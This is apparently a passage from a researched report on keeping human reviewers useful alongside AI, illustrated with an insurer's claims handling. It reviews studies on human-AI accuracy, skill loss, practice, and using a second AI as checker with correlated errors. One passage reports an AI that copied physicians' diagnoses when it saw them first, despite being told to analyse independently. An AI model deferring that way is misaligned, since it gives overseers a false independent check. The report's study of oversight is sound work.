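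A good deal of evidence supports this objection. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

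One of the experiments shows both patterns. The AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people and 69% for the two together. The AI was also right 73% of the time when classifying birds, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, a reviewer who improves the AI's results could start making them worse after losing skill.

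Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The results from 420 papers were much the same. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out the most unusual experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and the update doesn't cover long-term effects on skill.

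Trials with doctors have mostly had similar results. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians difficult written cases. Physicians with an AI system built for collaboration scored 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 87% to 90%. That was not significantly better than physicians with AI, but the physicians clearly weren't adding much. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two earlier trials in which physicians using GPT-4 didn't outperform GPT-4 alone either.

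People can also overrule the AI when it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in only 9.7%. They would have done better to accept all the advice, even if every override of wrong advice fixed a mistake.

The evidence from ordinary practice is harder to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Each radiologist's monthly workload nearly doubled, and patient mortality didn't change. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or stopped looking as hard. The unchanged mortality is reassuring, but it is a coarse measure because many missed or wrongly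 diagnosed clots would not affect it.

Some evidence favours keeping people involved. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses, groups combining people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models. People and the models tended to make different mistakes, which cancelled out. A claims handler who reads the AI's draft before forming an opinion loses much of that advantage.

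### Severe errors, the law and work that is hard to score

Accuracy studies usually count every error equally, which could hide the value of reviewers who catch the worst ones. Suppose an insurer's AI alone makes 500 ordinary errors a year at $2,000 each and five severe ones at $500,000 each, for a total loss of $3.5 million. With reviewers, ordinary errors rise to 800 because the reviewers spoil some sound drafts, but they catch three of the severe errors, so the loss falls to $2.6 million. After paying $750,000 for the reviewers' time, the insurer is $150,000 better off, even though the AI alone would be rated more accurate. But if the reviewers catch only one severe error, the loss is $3.6 million, which is more than with the AI alone even before the insurer pays them. People tend to miss rare errors, so an insurer that keeps reviewers for this reason should test how well they catch severe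 ones.

The law can also rule out full automation. The relevant comparison is then with people working alone, and AI usually improves on their results. But a legal duty to check doesn't make the check useful. If the insurer has to pay for a reviewer anyway and the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, each extra point of d is worth only $5,000 a year, so the insurer has little financial reason to help her check well. Accountability is a better argument for skill when customers can appeal, because someone then has to decide the claim afresh and explain the decision. A handler who has only approved drafts may be unable to do that.

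In some work, it is hard to show that the AI is better because there is no agreed right answer. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* tested written explanations of end-of-life care, which medical staff rated for medical validity. An estimated 85% of the AI drafts revised by physicians scored 4 or more, compared with 65% of texts written by physicians alone and 53% of those written by the AI alone. The study was small and used invented scenarios at one hospital, but in this study the physicians' revisions improved the AI drafts.

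Even when there is a right answer, the insurer needs skilled people to find out how often the AI gets it. If experts decide 3,000 claims from scratch and find no errors in the AI's versions, the insurer can be 95% confident that p is below 0.1%. At 30 minutes a claim, this check costs $67,500. The better performance of AI alone is therefore a good reason not to read every draft, but the insurer still needs people who could tell if the AI got worse.

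### Sending people only the doubtful cases

The insurer can have people check only some of the AI's work. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Online workers and an AI checked the sentences for factual accuracy. The AI judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was measured as the share of those judgements that agreed.

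| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 least certain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

On the 280 doubtful sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI was right 60.5% of the time. The researchers chose the cut-off partly because it worked well on these sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. The AI was also wrong on about 125 of the sentences it was confident about, and no person would see those under this arrangement.

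Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. The best policy they found lets the AI decide the cases where it is confident and gives people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results when people and AI did different parts of the work, although those studies may have differed in other ways.

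Suppose the claims AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, and the 5,000 drafts with the lowest confidence scores contain 60 of the 100 errors. In that group p is 1.2%, so even at d = 30% a check is worth $18, well above its cost. In the other 95,000 drafts a check is worth about 63 cents. Someone still has to confirm that the high-confidence drafts are as accurate as their scores imply. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) derives a minimum amount of expert evaluation that an organisation needs to control the error rate among the answers it releases.

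### One day a week without AI

Practice is the most obvious remedy for lost skill. In *The enrichment paradox*, a model published in March 2026, Park and colleagues report that requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more capability than doing nothing. At one point they also describe this as preserving the majority of human capability.

Their simulation doesn't support the second description. On a scale where 1 is full capability, people end up at 0.159 with no required practice and at 0.305 with 20%. The second figure is 92% higher, but it is still less than a third of full capability and below the paper's resilience threshold of 0.5. People exceeded that threshold only with 40% practice, the highest amount tested, which brought them to 0.528.

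The result also depends on assumptions that may not fit an office. It assumes that the AI has 90% of expert ability and can do 70% of the work, and that people copy colleagues who delegate. It also assumes that new workers arrive with only the average skill of the existing staff, so each generation starts lower. No experiment has tested the 20% figure. The studies of pilots suggest that recent practice matters, but they don't show how much practice is enough.

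For the insurer, handling 20% of live claims without AI would add 20 minutes to each of 20,000 claims and cost $300,000 a year. It would also let through more errors at first. Handlers working alone made mistakes in 1% of claims, whereas the AI with a reviewer who catches 80% of errors lets through 0.4%. The 120 extra errors would cost another $600,000. Practice on old claims avoids the cost of those errors, and the insurer can choose unusual claims that would rarely come up in a normal week.

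Practice on old claims probably has to be varied, as simulator training does, because pilots who had rehearsed the same few instrument failures did no better on new ones. A general course on AI is a weaker substitute, judging by the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

Employers can also give workers practice in other ways. Singh and colleagues list requiring newcomers to handle a minimum number of cases before they get AI, and widening access in stages. They also mention that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI.

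### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A handler who has to commit to a decision before she sees the draft gets practice on a real claim and can't simply agree with the draft. *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) tested answering first on 130 people, using two well-known brain teasers. People who answered first and then consulted ChatGPT got 67% right, compared with 49% of those who had ChatGPT from the start and 33% of those without it. But ChatGPT's answers were always correct, and the people who had tried first asked it about twice as many questions. The experiment shows that they made more use of good advice, but it did not test whether they would have caught bad advice.

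In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who decided before seeing the AI's opinion scored 82% overall and those who saw it first scored 85%, which was not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. So there is little evidence that deciding first makes the final decision more accurate.

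It may still preserve skill, though none of these studies lasted long enough to show that. For the insurer, it would be fairly cheap practice if it applied to only some claims. Deciding first on a random 5% of claims adds 20 minutes to each of 5,000 claims. This costs $75,000 a year, not counting the few minutes needed to compare the two decisions on each claim. The handler can also catch her own mistakes, because she sees the draft before the letter goes out.

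The AI shouldn't see the human's decision before it answers. In a sample of cases from the physicians' trial, the AI repeated all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but listed the same three only 3% of the time when it answered first. It had been instructed to analyse the case independently.

### Showing evidence instead of an answer

The AI can also help with the checking without giving its verdict. In the fact-checking study, people who saw the AI's labels, explanations and confidence relied on it too much. People who saw only its search results and quotations did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. In a claims office, software could similarly show the handler the relevant exclusion next to the plumber's report and let her decide whether it applies.

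But as the fact-checkers gained experience, the evidence stopped helping them, and the displays that pushed them towards an answer began to do harm. Jain and colleagues conclude that an organisation has to keep adjusting the help it gives.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 update they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations and more detailed displays changed how often people accepted the AI's advice but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

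Tools that withhold the answer can protect learners' skill, as the guided mathematics tutor did. But users can get round the restriction by asking another chatbot, and Maier and colleagues cite research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker students. In their own experiment with fractions, the messages about reliance on the AI roughly halved the odds that someone asked for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47). An insurer could show new recruits similar messages at very little cost.

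### A second AI as the checker

The cheapest reviewer is another AI. If an AI check costs 50 cents per draft and catches 30% of errors, it is worth using even at p = 0.1%, where the check is worth $1.50. A handler's time costs $7.50. Boredom doesn't affect the AI's checking, and the insurer can run it on every draft.

The main doubt about using a second AI as the checker is whether it will miss the first one's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI judge and found that they were wrong in the same places, even when the researchers switched to each vendor's more expensive models. Adding judges therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent, according to *Decomposing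 and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026). If every judge consistently makes the same mistake, there will be no disagreement to reveal it.

Some newer evidence is more encouraging. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the errors of three leading models from different companies overlapped by an average of only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. That leaves many errors for a second model to catch, but it doesn't prove that the models err independently, because the errors of models that are seldom wrong would overlap very little by chance.

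Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, use invented figures to show how to compare the rate at which a clinician and an AI are both wrong with the rate expected if their errors were independent. If the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the AI in 7.5%, independent errors would coincide in 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.7% of cases. If both are wrong in 1.5%, they fail together about twice as often as chance predicts. The paper cites a 1986 experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Some cases are hard for people and machines alike. But the paper also cites a study of medical cases in which errors differed more between a person and an AI than between two AIs, which is a reason to keep some human checking.

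An AI checker is worth less if it tends to miss the same errors as people, but it may still be worth buying. Suppose handlers miss 1,000 errors a year, and a second AI catches 60% of errors in general. If its errors were independent of theirs, it would catch 600 of the 1,000 and save $3 million. If it mostly misses the errors that handlers miss, it might catch only 200, but that still saves $1 million, and running it costs $50,000 plus the time spent on false alarms. The insurer would be making a mistake if it dismissed its handlers because it expected to save the full $3 million.

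Measuring the overlap on real cases takes a very large sample. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a pair whose shared errors exceed 1.2 times the chance level. At the error rates in their example, an independent pair would clearly pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. An insurer that already plants errors in its drafts can get a rough answer sooner by running the second AI on the same drafts and counting how many errors it catches among those the handlers missed.
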